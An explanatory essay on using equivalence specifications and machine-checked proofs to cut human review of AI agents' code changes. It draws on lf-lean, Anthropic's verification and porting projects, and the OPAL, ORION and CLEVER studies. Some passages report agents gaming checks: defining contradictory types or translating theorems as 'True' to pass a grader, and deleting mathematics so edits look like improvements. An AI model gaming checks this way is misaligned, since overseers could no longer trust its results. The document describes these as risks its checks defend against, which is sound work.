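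Companies may use agents differently from volunteers because agents cost money. According to *Agentic Much?*, developers whose employers pay for agents may use them more heavily and run several at once. A company with an old payroll system might also have years of postponed refactoring for agents to do, while a new open-source project has little. No public count can show whether these differences make behavior-preserving changes more common in private code.

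Even for public code, these figures describe the purposes of changes, or edits that look like refactorings. Nobody compared how the programs behaved before and after the changes across AIDev's 33,596 pull requests.

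## How one equivalence specification can cover many changes

To compare behavior across thousands of changes, somebody has to state what each new program must have in common with the old one. Writing those statements individually could easily take as long as reviewing the changes. Theorem Labs, a startup that builds tools for proving code correct, proposes that people instead write a single rule that produces all of them. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, calls this rule a task-level specification generator.

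### A rule that writes specifications

A task is a kind of work, such as refactoring code or translating it into another language. The generator is a function that takes any instance of the task and returns the statement its solution must satisfy. For refactoring, it could take the old program and return the requirement that the chosen observer detect no difference between the old and new versions on any input that matters. For the shop's checkout method, the new version would have to print the same receipt as the old one for every basket. People choose the observer and the inputs and review the rule once. They can then reuse it for later refactorings without writing a new specification each time.

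One equivalence specification can cover many changes because the old program defines the details of the required behavior. Theorem Labs argues that even new features can often reuse the specifications of existing ones.

Using the old program also avoids a common weakness of specifications that people write from scratch. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) discusses a collection of programs in which 10% of the expert-written specifications turned out to be wrong. The paper's own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. It also gives an example of a specification that is too loose. The method should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but the specification requires only that the result be at least a, so a method that always returned a would pass. An equivalence specification would catch this, because the old method returns b whenever b is larger.

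A mistake in the generator affects every change it covers. If the rule for refactoring left out the exceptions a program throws, for instance, every refactoring that made a program crash in a new way would pass. So a generator should be reviewed much more carefully than any single specification.

### Why the author supplies a proof

Even when we know exactly what a new program must do, we still have to check whether it does so. No procedure can decide this for every pair of old and new programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

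Suppose an equivalence checker always gave the right answer. For any program P, someone could write two new programs. The first runs P, hides whatever P prints, and then prints "done". The second prints "done" immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops, because if P runs forever, the first never prints "done". So someone could use the checker to tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

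Many pairs of programs are still easy to compare, and a tool can get around the impossibility by sometimes answering "don't know". Theorem Labs instead requires the author of the change, here an AI agent, to supply a proof that the two versions are equivalent. A proof checker then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which is routine for a computer even when the proof was hard to find.

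Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that even a model that often makes things up can write these proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so people can examine it thoroughly. However, the checker also rejects correct changes if their author can't find a proof, and those changes go back to tests or a human reader.

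### From source to graded proof

Theorem Labs built a prototype called rocq-dove for translating code from Rocq to Lean. Both are proof assistants, languages in which people can write programs, make statements about them and prove those statements with a built-in proof checker. A translation goes through five steps:

1. From the Rocq source, rocq-dove derives the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
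2. An AI agent writes a Lean version of the source, using the theorem as a guide.
3. An existing tool, rocq-lean-import, converts the Lean version back into Rocq. This is necessary because the theorem compares two pieces of Rocq code.
4. The agent writes a proof that the original source and the converted version are equivalent.
5. The grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves exactly the theorem from the first step, and that it relies on no unsupported assumptions. If the proof fails, the agent revises the proof or the translation.

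To prevent cheating, the grader also rejects translations that define something in a way that contradicts the assumptions about it. For example, a Rocq program can assume that the real numbers exist and have certain properties without defining them. An agent could define them in Lean as an empty collection while keeping the assumption that the collection isn't empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could then "prove" that a wrong translation was right.

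People have to trust the generator, the grader and the conversion tool, but not the agent. If rocq-lean-import converted some Lean code incorrectly, the agent could supply a valid proof about a different program.

### What counts as an equivalent translation

Rocq treats two data types as different if they come from different files, even when their definitions match word for word. A strict equality check would therefore reject every translation, so rocq-dove starts from isomorphism, a reversible matching between two types.

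Suppose a Rocq program has a type called Day, with seven values, and a function called next that gives the next working day. The Lean version has its own type, Day′. An isomorphism consists of two functions, "to" and "from", that convert between the types without losing anything:

from(to(d)) = d for every d in Day, and to(from(e)) = e for every e in Day′.

A value in Day′ correctly translates d if it equals to(d). The translated function next′ is correct if

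to(next(d)) = next′(to(d)) for every d in Day.

If next′ gives Saturday as the working day after Friday, the equation fails for Friday.

Plain isomorphism is too lenient a test for translations of statements. In both languages, a statement is a type whose values are its proofs. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as the same, so every true statement is a type with exactly one value. Any two such types are isomorphic, because the single value of one can be matched with the single value of the other. An agent could therefore pass the test by translating every theorem in a book as "True". Theorem Labs gives the example that "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", as long as the compiler was correct.

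The solution, which Theorem Labs calls typewise isomorphism, also requires the parts of a statement to match. Write a compound type as F(A, B), where A and B are its parts and F is the way it combines them. A translation must have the form F′(A′, B′), where A ≅ A′ and B ≅ B′ (the sign ≅ means "corresponds to"). In addition, F′ must combine parts in the same way as F, whatever the parts are. So for all C, C′, D and D′,

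if C ≅ C′ and D ≅ D′, then F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′).

"1 = 1" no longer translates "2 = 2" because, although both are equations, the number 1 doesn't correspond to the number 2. "True" fails as well, because it isn't an equation and has no numbers.

### Translating a textbook

Theorem Labs tried rocq-dove on *Logical Foundations*, an interactive textbook about functional programming and formal reasoning about programs. A mixture of AI models translated and verified 1,237 of the book's 1,276 statements (97%) without human help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. People spent about 15 hours solving those six by hand, and the models then finished the rest.

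More than 90% of the statements build on earlier ones, and some depend on as many as 61. Models did badly when they had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, and they never succeeded with more than nine dependencies. So Theorem Labs gave them the earlier translations, already verified, and asked only for the next one. Rocq checks that the translations fit together. The same approach may help with large programs, whose parts also build on each other, provided those parts have clear boundaries.

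The book's statements take up about 6,000 lines of Rocq, and their translations about 25,000 lines of Lean. The equivalence proofs take up about 215,000 lines, or roughly 36 lines of proof for each line of source. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a much lower ratio for CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct with eight lines of proof for each line of the compiler. But the length of the models' proofs matters less, because nobody has to read them.

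Without such proofs, people have to check translations by reading them. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues used language models to translate 478 of 488 theorems into Rocq. Experts then checked 150 of the translations and found three errors. At the same rate, the other 328 would contain six or seven more.

### Was it really 350 times faster?

Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.5 person-years to write the equivalence proofs, and that its own 15-hour effort was therefore more than 350 times faster. The 2.5 person-years figure is extrapolated from earlier verification projects, where the median was 2,558 lines of verified code per person per year.

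*lf-lean* describes applying this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, which would give 84 years, but the rate counts lines of the verified program, not lines of proof. Applying it to the 6,000 lines of source gives about 2.3 years, which is probably where the estimate comes from. Applying it to the 25,000 lines of Lean would give almost ten years. Theorem Labs' figure is the most cautious of the three, but it may still be too high, because the earlier projects included an operating system's core and a compiler, and people might get through textbook statements much faster.

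The 15 hours are also an incomplete count, because they cover only the six statements that people solved and leave out the time spent building rocq-dove and running the agents, in a project with 11 credited people. That extra time per change shrinks if people reuse the generator on a lot of other code. So the 350 is better treated as a rough estimate of the saving on the next book of similar difficulty than as the saving on this one.

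Longer statements were much harder. Theorem Labs rated the difficulty of each statement by how much computing the models needed to solve it. Among statements that added 8 to 13 lines to what came before, 79% were rated easy. The share fell to 50% at 14 to 16 lines, 13% at 17 to 19 lines, and zero at 20 lines or more. Many ordinary methods are longer than 20 lines. Still, the models eventually solved all but six statements, so a hard one usually just took more attempts. The ratings are informal, because Theorem Labs didn't run a separate evaluation to produce them.

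A textbook is also an easier setting in other ways. The models had probably seen its statements in training, although proving a translation correct is a different task from proving the original statement. More importantly, a function in Rocq always finishes and gives the same result for the same input, whereas ordinary programs read files, wait for networks and sometimes run forever. To prove anything about ordinary programs, someone must first describe the programming language and its environment mathematically. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so an error in that description can make the proof worthless.

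Theorem Labs has a commercial reason to present the result favorably. VentureBeat reports that the company has raised $6 million and that its tools are for engineering teams that need guarantees before they merge changes. But the company has published the translations and proofs, so outsiders can run the checker, though they can't check the speedup in the same way.

### Proofs about ordinary software

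The size limit already looks outdated. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported on a joint project with Theorem Labs in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions the computer runs.

This project also generated its specifications automatically. The libraries already had fuzz tests that check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the researchers converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that the program would not fail on any input up to 64 MB. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that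 fuzzing had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 entry points (the places where the tests call the libraries) and assume a simplified model of the processor and of Linux. They are also much weaker than equivalence. A shop program that charges 25% tax instead of 20% would pass, because it doesn't crash. Still, the project shows that one rule can produce useful specifications for more than a hundred real libraries, and that models can now write proofs about code of realistic size.

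### Cheaper checks for narrower changes

For some kinds of change, a machine can confirm equivalence without a long proof. The simplest method is to compile both versions and compare the compiled code. If the instructions are identical, the two programs behave the same in every observable way, including how long they take to run. This works for edits to comments and spacing, and often for renamed local variables.

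The comparison is very strict, however. A compiled file may record line numbers or the date, so a tool has to remove them first. The commit that introduced DIRECTION_MARKER_RECEIVE would be a borderline case. If the programmer declared the name as a constant, Java's compiler copies its value, "< ", to wherever the program uses the name. The printing method then compiles to the same instructions as before, but its class gains a stored value. A tool that compares whole classes would reject the commit, though one that compares methods would accept the printing method.

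Compilers rewrite programs to make them faster, so they need equivalence checks too. CompCert's developers proved that their compiler always preserves behavior. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed an easier alternative, translation validation, which checks the result each time the compiler runs. The validator compares the program before and after compilation, regardless of how the compiler changed it, so one specification covers every optimization, including those not yet invented.

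Alive2, a validator for the widely used LLVM compiler framework, takes each pair of old and new functions and uses an automatic solver to look for an input on which the new function does something the old one could not have done. If the solver finds one, it reports that input as evidence of a bug. Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of repetitions, so it can miss differences that appear later.

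The comparison goes in only one direction because the old program may leave some behavior open. Take the C expression x + 1 > x, where x is an int. It is true for every x below the maximum int, and C leaves the result at the maximum undefined, so a compiler may replace the expression with "true". Strict equivalence would forbid both this replacement and its reverse, but only the reverse is wrong, because it would introduce undefined behavior into a program that had none.

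For many of Google's largest code changes, people approve a pattern instead of reading every edit. *Software Engineering at Google* describes the process. A committee first considers the proposed change. A tool then splits it into many small edits, tests them and sends them out for review. A reviewer with authority over the whole codebase can use software to approve every edit that fits the expected pattern, and read only the unusual ones. In one such change, Google replaced more than 500,000 uses of the C++ class scoped_ptr with the standard class std::unique_ptr.

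This is probably the most practical of the three methods for a company with good tests, because it needs no mathematics and works in any programming language. But approval depends on an expert's judgment that the pattern is safe. If the pattern changes behavior in an unusual context that the tests don't cover, the software will approve that edit along with the others.

### Ports judged against the old program

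A port is a rewrite of a program in another language. Its equivalence specification covers the whole program, and AI agents have made it much cheaper to produce a port that might satisfy it. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, September 2026) describes moving the software that runs GitHub's coding agent to about 800,000 lines of Rust, a rewrite that GitHub could not have afforded before agents.

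Anthropic gives more detail about two ports by its own staff. Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The agents produced a million lines in less than two weeks, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run against both versions. The Rust version passed all of them before it replaced the Zig version.

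After the port, 19 things that had worked before no longer did. The team has fixed all of these regressions. Nineteen is few for a million lines, but each one got past a large test suite, and the count includes only those that somebody noticed. The port also brought welcome differences. In one benchmark, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB, which a specification that required memory use to stay the same would have counted as a failure.

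For the other port, Mike Krieger used hundreds of agents over a weekend to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Krieger had no test suite that would run on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran each version through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. Any difference in behavior counted as a bug. Claude then wrote more tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing what failed. A final check compared the output of every command with that of the Python original.

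Anthropic recommends testing the comparison before relying on it. It should pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin that makes this routine reusable. The plugin runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, allows decimal numbers to differ up to a stated limit, and plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. Its highest verdict is "PROVEN", which is too strong for a comparison on chosen inputs.

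Programs that customers already depend on take longer to verify, even when the specification is as short as "match the old API". Claude took about a week to write the first version of the core of Anthropic's new Messages API, which customers' programs use to reach Claude. Testing and human review then took months, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of live systems often rely on quirks that no test covers, as Hyrum's law predicts. The engineers checked the new version, which uses about 70% less processor time per request, against the old Python version, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

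LiteLLM, which sells software that connects programs to AI models, limits the risk by moving one type of request at a time. Each type must pass every test that compares the two versions and then run in production before work on the next begins.

These cases show what successful ports can cost. The companies all sell AI products or related software, and have little reason to write about a port they abandoned.

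### New proofs of the same theorem

The equivalence specification is especially simple for libraries of mathematical proofs. Somebody who uses a theorem relies on what it states, so a programmer can replace the proof as long as the statement keeps its meaning and the checker accepts the new proof. When Theorem Labs translated *Logical Foundations*, for most theorems the models translated only the statement, because the proof has almost no effect on the rest of the code.

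A proof can be much longer than the statement it proves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The result fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If someone cut the proof to a tenth of its length, a reviewer would only need to confirm that the statement, the definitions behind it and the basic assumptions had not changed.

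Much of the work on such libraries is maintenance. *OPAL* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 27,594 commits to mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, and found that 41.4% improved existing material without adding new mathematics. One commit replaced a 25-line proof with a two-line one.

But many of these commits change statements or names, by making a theorem more general, renaming it or deleting duplicates. Liu and colleagues sorted maintenance commits into six categories, three of which should leave every statement unchanged: shortening proofs (1,271 commits), moving or splitting files (1,373) and speeding up compilation (266). Together, these three categories make up at most 10.5% of all the commits. The total share that leaves every statement unchanged could be higher, because at least 3,554 maintenance commits fit none of the six categories.

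Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do this maintenance without damaging the mathematics. They gave agents 162 tasks from 18 projects, such as making the code shorter or faster to check. An agent can easily shorten a project by deleting a theorem, so the researchers wrote one contract for every task. Each project has a plan that identifies its main theorems, and their statements must stay the same. The agent may rewrite the supporting theorems but generally may not remove them. The contract also covers the definitions that the main theorems use, because otherwise an agent could redefine "prime number" and change what a theorem about primes means without changing its wording.

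Under this contract, Claude Opus 4.8 made a valid improvement in 122 of the 162 tasks, or 75.3%. When the researchers removed the contract from the agent's environment, 48% of the apparent improvements later failed the check, most often because the agent had deleted mathematics. Telling the agent the rules without enforcing them reduced the failures to 7%. Only a check outside the agent's control could detect the remaining failures, which looked like real improvements.

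## Where people must decide what the program should do

Proving that a new program matches the old one only helps if the old program did what people want. Often it didn't, or people now want something else. A change can take its standard of correctness from

- the old program, when behavior should stay as it was or go back to what it was,
- a general property that any program should have, such as not crashing or not misusing memory,
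- a new decision about what this particular program should do.

A machine can check code against the old program or a general property without knowing what the program is for. It can also check code against a new decision about what the program should do, but only after somebody has made that decision and written it down precisely.

### Bug fixes can need any of these standards

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function called differential_entropy that estimates how unpredictable a set of numbers is. A developer changed it to work with more kinds of arrays, and afterwards its result for the same 14 numbers went from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The case comes from *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025), which presents Testora, a tool that looks for unintended changes in behavior. Nobody had asked for different mathematics, so a correct fix brings back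 2.3588. The standard for the fix is the version from before the mistake, not the faulty version that comes just before the fix.

In Keras, a library for building neural networks, a change made the code that unpacks ZIP files look up a file name in the wrong place, so it crashed. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, report this bug among eight that project maintainers confirmed. You don't need to know anything about neural networks to see that a crash is wrong. But "don't crash" is only part of the standard, because a fix that silently skipped the file would also stop the crash. (Nor is every error a bug, since programs often raise an exception on purpose to reject bad input.)

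Marshmallow, a Python library that checks data, used to reject the addresses of local files if they didn't name a host, the computer that holds the file. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer submitted a change to accept them, with a title that began with "Fix". No general property of programs determines whether the library should have rejected these addresses, so somebody had to decide that they were valid.

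So a reviewer can't tell from the word "fix" which standard applies, even when the change really is a bug fix. Herzig and colleagues found that it often wasn't. Most changes also need more than one standard. The Marshmallow developer made a new decision about file addresses, but every ordinary web address should have passed or failed as before.

### Partial equivalence

A specification can combine the old program with a new decision. Let old(x) and new(x) be what the chosen observer detects when the two versions run on input x. Let S be the set of inputs that the change should not affect, and let Q be the new requirement for all the others. The new program is correct if

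new(x) = old(x) for every x in S, and

new(x) meets Q for every x outside S.

If S contains every input, this is ordinary equivalence, as in a refactoring. If S is empty, the old program doesn't determine any of the new program's behavior, so somebody has to specify all of it.

Suppose the shop ships orders of $50 or more for free and charges $5 to ship smaller ones. The owner now wants members to get free shipping on orders of $30 or more.

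| Order | Shipping now | Shipping after the change | In S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, under $50 | $5 | $5 | Yes |
| Non-member, $50 or more | Free | Free | Yes |
| Member, under $30 | $5 | $5 | Yes |
| Member, $30 to $49.99 | $5 | Free | No |
| Member, $50 or more | Free | Free | Yes |

Q is "shipping is free". There are 20,002 possible orders if we count every total from $0 to $100 in one-cent steps, for both members and non-members. Of these, 18,002 are in S, and a computer can compare the two versions on all of them in moments. It can check the other 2,000 against Q just as easily.

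But the computer can't work out S or Q from the old program, which charges members and non-members the same $5 for a $35 order. One of those charges is wrong only because the owner has decided it should be different.

S can be too small or too large. Suppose somebody puts only non-members' orders in S, because the change is about members, and has Q require free shipping for members' orders of $30 or more. Neither S nor Q then covers members' orders under $30, so an agent could raise their shipping to $9 and the check would pass. Or suppose somebody puts every order under $50 in S because the rule for small orders seems settled. A member's $35 order must then cost $5 to ship, so the check rejects every program that gives members the free shipping the owner offered.

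Q can also be too loose, and experts don't always notice. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### When nobody writes down S

Developers usually describe what they want to change and leave the rest unsaid. yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, used to fail when a post on the membership site Patreon contained a dead link to a Vimeo video. A developer added a step that tests each link first and tries something else if the link is dead. But the code had already converted the link into a form that only yt-dlp's Vimeo component can read, and it used a general-purpose function for the test. Every link failed, so posts with valid links stopped working too.

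Fu and colleagues use this case to introduce ORION, a tool in which a language model drafts both S and Q. The model uses the developer's description and the code to list, in plain English, which behavior should stay the same and which should change. ORION then generates tests for both lists and runs them on the old and new versions. For yt-dlp, the list of behavior that should stay the same included "Posts with working vimeo embeds should extract successfully as before". The resulting test passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

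The lists seem to help a lot. The researchers tried ORION on 154 Python pull requests, half of which had broken something. It flagged 83, of which 49 were real regressions, and missed 28 other regressions. When they skipped the lists and had the model write tests straight from the diff, recall fell from 64% to 26%. Only 6 of the 49 correct detections relied on the list of preserved behavior alone. The other 43 relied at least partly on a statement of what was supposed to change.

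These results are not good enough to let a model choose S and Q unsupervised. About 40% of ORION's warnings were false alarms, and in 11 of the 49 correct detections, the evidence didn't clearly match the regression that developers had reported. These figures come from runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, and stronger models may well do better. ORION gave 28 warnings on 1,459 recently merged pull requests. The researchers could still reproduce 19 of those warnings, and nine looked like real bugs, including the Keras crash.

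PatchGuru works similarly but handles only pull requests that change a single function. It gave 39 warnings across 400 such pull requests, and 24 were correct. Seven of the correct warnings were about mistakes in the documentation, not the code.

### Are new features mostly old behavior?

Theorem Labs makes a claim that, if true, would greatly reduce the work of writing Q. As codebases grow, it argues, a lot of feature work becomes a behavior-preserving transformation of features that already exist. The specification for a new feature is then "a simple corollary" of the old ones. This claim takes up one sentence in the introduction to lf-lean, with no data, so the premises have to be filled in. It seems to need at least four:

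1. The program already does most of what the new feature should do, somewhere else.
2. The existing feature has a specification, or works well enough to serve as one.
3. The program's parts have clear boundaries, so that what someone has proved about one part still holds when another part uses it.
4. The relation between the old feature and the new one is short enough for a person to check.

The claim is strongest for features that offer existing behavior in a new place. Suppose the shop adds a phone app. The specification for its prices can be one line: for every basket, the app charges what the website charges. Nobody has to write out the rules for tax, discounts and shipping again. A larger program has more existing behavior for new features to reuse, which is presumably why Theorem Labs expects the share to rise.

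Even the members' offer fits surprisingly well. If t is the order total in dollars, the whole rule for members is

new(t, member) = old(t + 20, member).

A member's $30 order now ships the way a $50 order used to, and a $29 order ships the way a $49 order did. The new feature is the old program run with $20 added to the member's order total, and a machine could check that the two are equivalent.

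Analyzing the old program can't produce the number 20, because it comes from the owner's decision to start free shipping at $30. Somebody must also decide whether the app should charge the same prices as the website, since some shops offer discounts only in their apps. A new specification can be much shorter if it borrows from old ones, and still contain the whole decision.

The third premise is also doubtful for large programs. Features affect each other, as when a member pays with a gift card, uses a coupon and returns half the order. Ten features make 45 pairs that could interact, and a hundred make 4,950. Theorem Labs itself warns that many bugs come from such interactions and that the number of bugs grows faster than the code. That is a good reason to want verification, but also a reason to doubt that old specifications will simply carry over. Checking each part against its interface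 worked for the textbook, but the parts of a ten-year-old payroll system are much less cleanly separated.

The second premise often fails too. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* that real codebases rarely have formal specifications. Without one, the old feature has to serve as its own specification, including any mistakes.

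The claim is plausible if it means that people will need to write less specification. Researchers could test this by measuring, in a sample of real features, how much of each feature's required behavior follows from existing functions. It's much less plausible that people will have fewer decisions to make. Customers can notice a new app, so adding one changes behavior even if parts of it copy the website.

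### Equivalence preserves bugs and security holes

Suppose the shop's checkout accepts negative quantities. A customer with $100 of goods can add minus one hat at $40 and pay $60. An agent refactors checkout and proves that the new version charges the same as the old one for every basket, including this one, so the customer can still cheat the shop. If the agent had fixed the problem by rejecting negative quantities, the equivalence check would have failed.

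Accidental changes in behavior are fairly often welcome. Pradel found 30 pull requests that changed behavior in ways their developers hadn't intended. Nineteen introduced a bug, and the other 11 fixed one. A strict equivalence check that detected these differences would have reported all 30 as failures. Someone should probably review accidental fixes anyway, since users may have come to rely on the bug, but blocking them automatically would be a mistake.

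Comparing versions can also miss a failed bug fix. If the fix doesn't work, both versions behave the same and the comparison shows no problem. Le-Cong and colleagues criticize Testora for this. PatchGuru can catch such cases when a model has written down what should change, though it too treats the old version as otherwise correct.

When people know about a bug, they can use partial equivalence to handle it. For example, they can remove baskets with negative quantities from S and add a requirement to Q that checkout reject them. Inputs that trigger unknown bugs stay in S, so the specification requires the new program to reproduce those bugs. Checks for general properties, such as not crashing, will find some of them but would not catch the basket with minus one hat.

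### Writing a decision down

AI models have become very good at turning short requests into formal specifications. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 161 small programming problems. For each, the model had to write a Lean specification from a description in ordinary English and prove it equivalent to a human-written one that it couldn't see while drafting its own. It then had to write a program and prove that the program met the human-written specification. But even the best systems completed all the steps for only one problem, adding two whole numbers.

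Within about a year, Ye and colleagues' tool VeriSpecGen, using Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 86.6% at writing specifications for VERINA, another collection of Lean problems. The tool first splits a request into single requirements and writes tests for each. If a draft specification fails a test, the tool traces the failure to a requirement and repairs only that part. One request, for example, was to find the most frequent element in a list. In the list [1, 2], each number appears once, and the first draft wrongly accepted 2 as well as 1. VeriSpecGen traced the error to the requirement for breaking ties and corrected that part of the specification.

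CLEVER turned out to be a poor measure of what newer models can do. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on all 161 problems and studied every failure. They concluded that 80 of the human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators agreed on all 80. The person writing the specification had misused Lean in 48 of them, for example by writing "and" where the specification needed "if … then", and had misread the request in 21.

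Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a reasonable specification for 159 of the 161 problems in at least one attempt. The agents mostly judged for themselves whether a specification was reasonable, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. Claude also wrote a program and proved that it met a reasonable specification for 151 of the 157 problems that had no other defects. Under CLEVER's original rules it completed only 59 problems, largely because those rules required it to match incorrect specifications.

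These functions are small and self-contained, so they are far easier to specify than a change to a large program. Lahiri lists specifying such changes as an open problem, because the specification has to capture what should change and also fit everything that should stay the same. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, argues that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. That is a fair point about specifications written by people. Models can now do much of the writing, but somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it's right.

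### Making the decision

A perfect specification can still describe the wrong program. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], dropping both. A model can specify either behavior correctly, but only the person who made the request knows which is right, and they may not have thought about it until asked.

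Sosso and colleagues found that for 13 of CLEVER's problems, the human-written specification was sound, but the models never matched it because they had read the request in another defensible way. The most common disagreements were about the limits of what a function should accept, such as how to handle an unusual input.

The researchers also asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of a request. Claude had earlier failed to match the human-written specification for 24 requests where that specification was sound. Writing out every reading produced a match for only nine of them. So a model asked to cover every reasonable reading can still miss the one somebody had in mind.

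A tool can also make a decision without anyone noticing. VeriSpecGen gets the expected answers for its tests by running a reference program, which a model may have written. If the request doesn't mention ties, whatever that program returns for [1, 2] becomes the requirement.

Larger design problems leave even more decisions open. At a September 2025 seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented a preliminary comparison of people and AI agents designing search-and-rescue drones. According to *Specification Engineering*, the seminar report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, the agents tended to commit to details too early and lose track of context. They produced documents that looked like specifications but couldn't be used as specifications, which Castillo-Effen called "specifictions". He concluded that people can't reliably hand this work to agents without oversight. Agents have improved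 a great deal since then, but they still can't get an owner's preferences from a request that omits them.

### Small decisions in routine tasks

It would be manageable if people only had to make one decision per feature. But an ordinary task can contain dozens of small ones that nobody thought to mention. Take the members' offer again:

- Does a $32 basket qualify if the customer has a $5 coupon?
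- Does buying a $30 gift card count?
- What about a customer who becomes a member during checkout?
- Is express delivery free too?

Each answer changes S or Q. An agent given only "free shipping for members from $30" has to choose every answer itself, and it will usually do so without telling anybody. If it faces 20 such choices and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. So a task that looks routine may need almost as much human attention as one that looks like design.

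The Marshmallow change involved a choice like this. The developer wanted the validator to accept local file addresses, but it accepted them only when "file" was in lowercase. PatchGuru reported this, and the project's developers agreed that it was a bug. A reviewer could easily have approved the change without thinking about capitals.

The reply to this argument is that most small choices don't need a person to make them. For many, the obvious default is to leave things as they are. If express delivery has always cost extra, the program should keep charging for it until somebody asks for a change. Putting express orders in S settles that choice, and a machine can check it. Other choices make no difference that any user would care about.

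For the rest, a tool can ask people only about the cases that matter. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, has a model write several candidate programs for the same request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then asks a person about those inputs, and the person answers yes, no or undefined. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" eliminates every candidate that keeps repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

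This is a strong reply for small functions, because answering a few concrete questions is much easier than reading code or a page of Lean. Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs. A more basic weakness is that TiCoder can only generate questions about choices on which its candidates differ. If every candidate subtracts the coupon before checking the $30 threshold, the shop's owner won't be asked about that choice and may not learn of it until a member complains.

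## How much human review equivalence checks could replace

Equivalence checks could mainly replace the review of changes meant to preserve behavior, because they can't determine what a program should do. At most about a third of coding agents' pull requests are of this kind, according to the labels in AIDev. A reasonable guess is that the checks could replace about 20% of review effort, after allowing for wrong labels, mistakes and cases that a machine can't settle. That would let the same team oversee about a quarter more work.

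### What each kind of change would need

Of AIDev's 33,596 labeled pull requests, 2,816 (8.4%) are marked refactor, perf or style. These edit the program's own code, so a checker has to compare the old and new versions. Comparing compiled code is enough for some style changes, but most refactorings need a proof or a tool that recognizes each step as safe. For perf changes, the check has to ignore speed, so it can confirm that the results are the same but not that the program got faster.

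Documentation and tests add another 6,243 pull requests, which brings the share to 27.0%. For these, a tool mostly has to confirm that only documentation, comments and test files changed. Someone may still need to read the documentation to check that it is true. Tests need a further check because changes to them should also preserve things like the meaning of each expected result, as Liang and colleagues point out. If an agent changes "the total must be $120" to "the total must be a number", the shop's program stays the same, but the test no longer catches a wrong tax rate. To detect this, a tool can plant bugs in the program and compare how many the old and new tests catch.

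Build, ci and chore add 1,934 more, for a share of 32.7%, but equivalence checks probably couldn't clear many of them. The definitions Watanabe and colleagues used include updates to outside libraries in both build and chore. A new library version may behave differently, and sometimes that is the reason for updating. A tool would have to compare two versions of code that nobody on the team wrote. A change to a ci script can also stop it from running tests that would have caught a later mistake.

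### An estimate with assumed values

For each group of labels, the share of pull requests that a machine could clear is

coverage = share meant to preserve behavior × share of those that do × share of those that a machine can confirm.

Only the first column of percentages below comes from AIDev. The next two are assumptions.

| Labels | Share of pull requests | Preserve behavior (assumed) | Machine can confirm it (assumed) | Coverage |
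|---|---|---|---|---|
| refactor, perf, style | 8.4% | 90% | 50% | 3.8% |
| docs, test | 18.6% | 80% | 95% | 14.1% |
| build, ci, chore | 5.8% | 50% | 20% | 0.6% |
| All of these | 32.7% | | | 18.5% |

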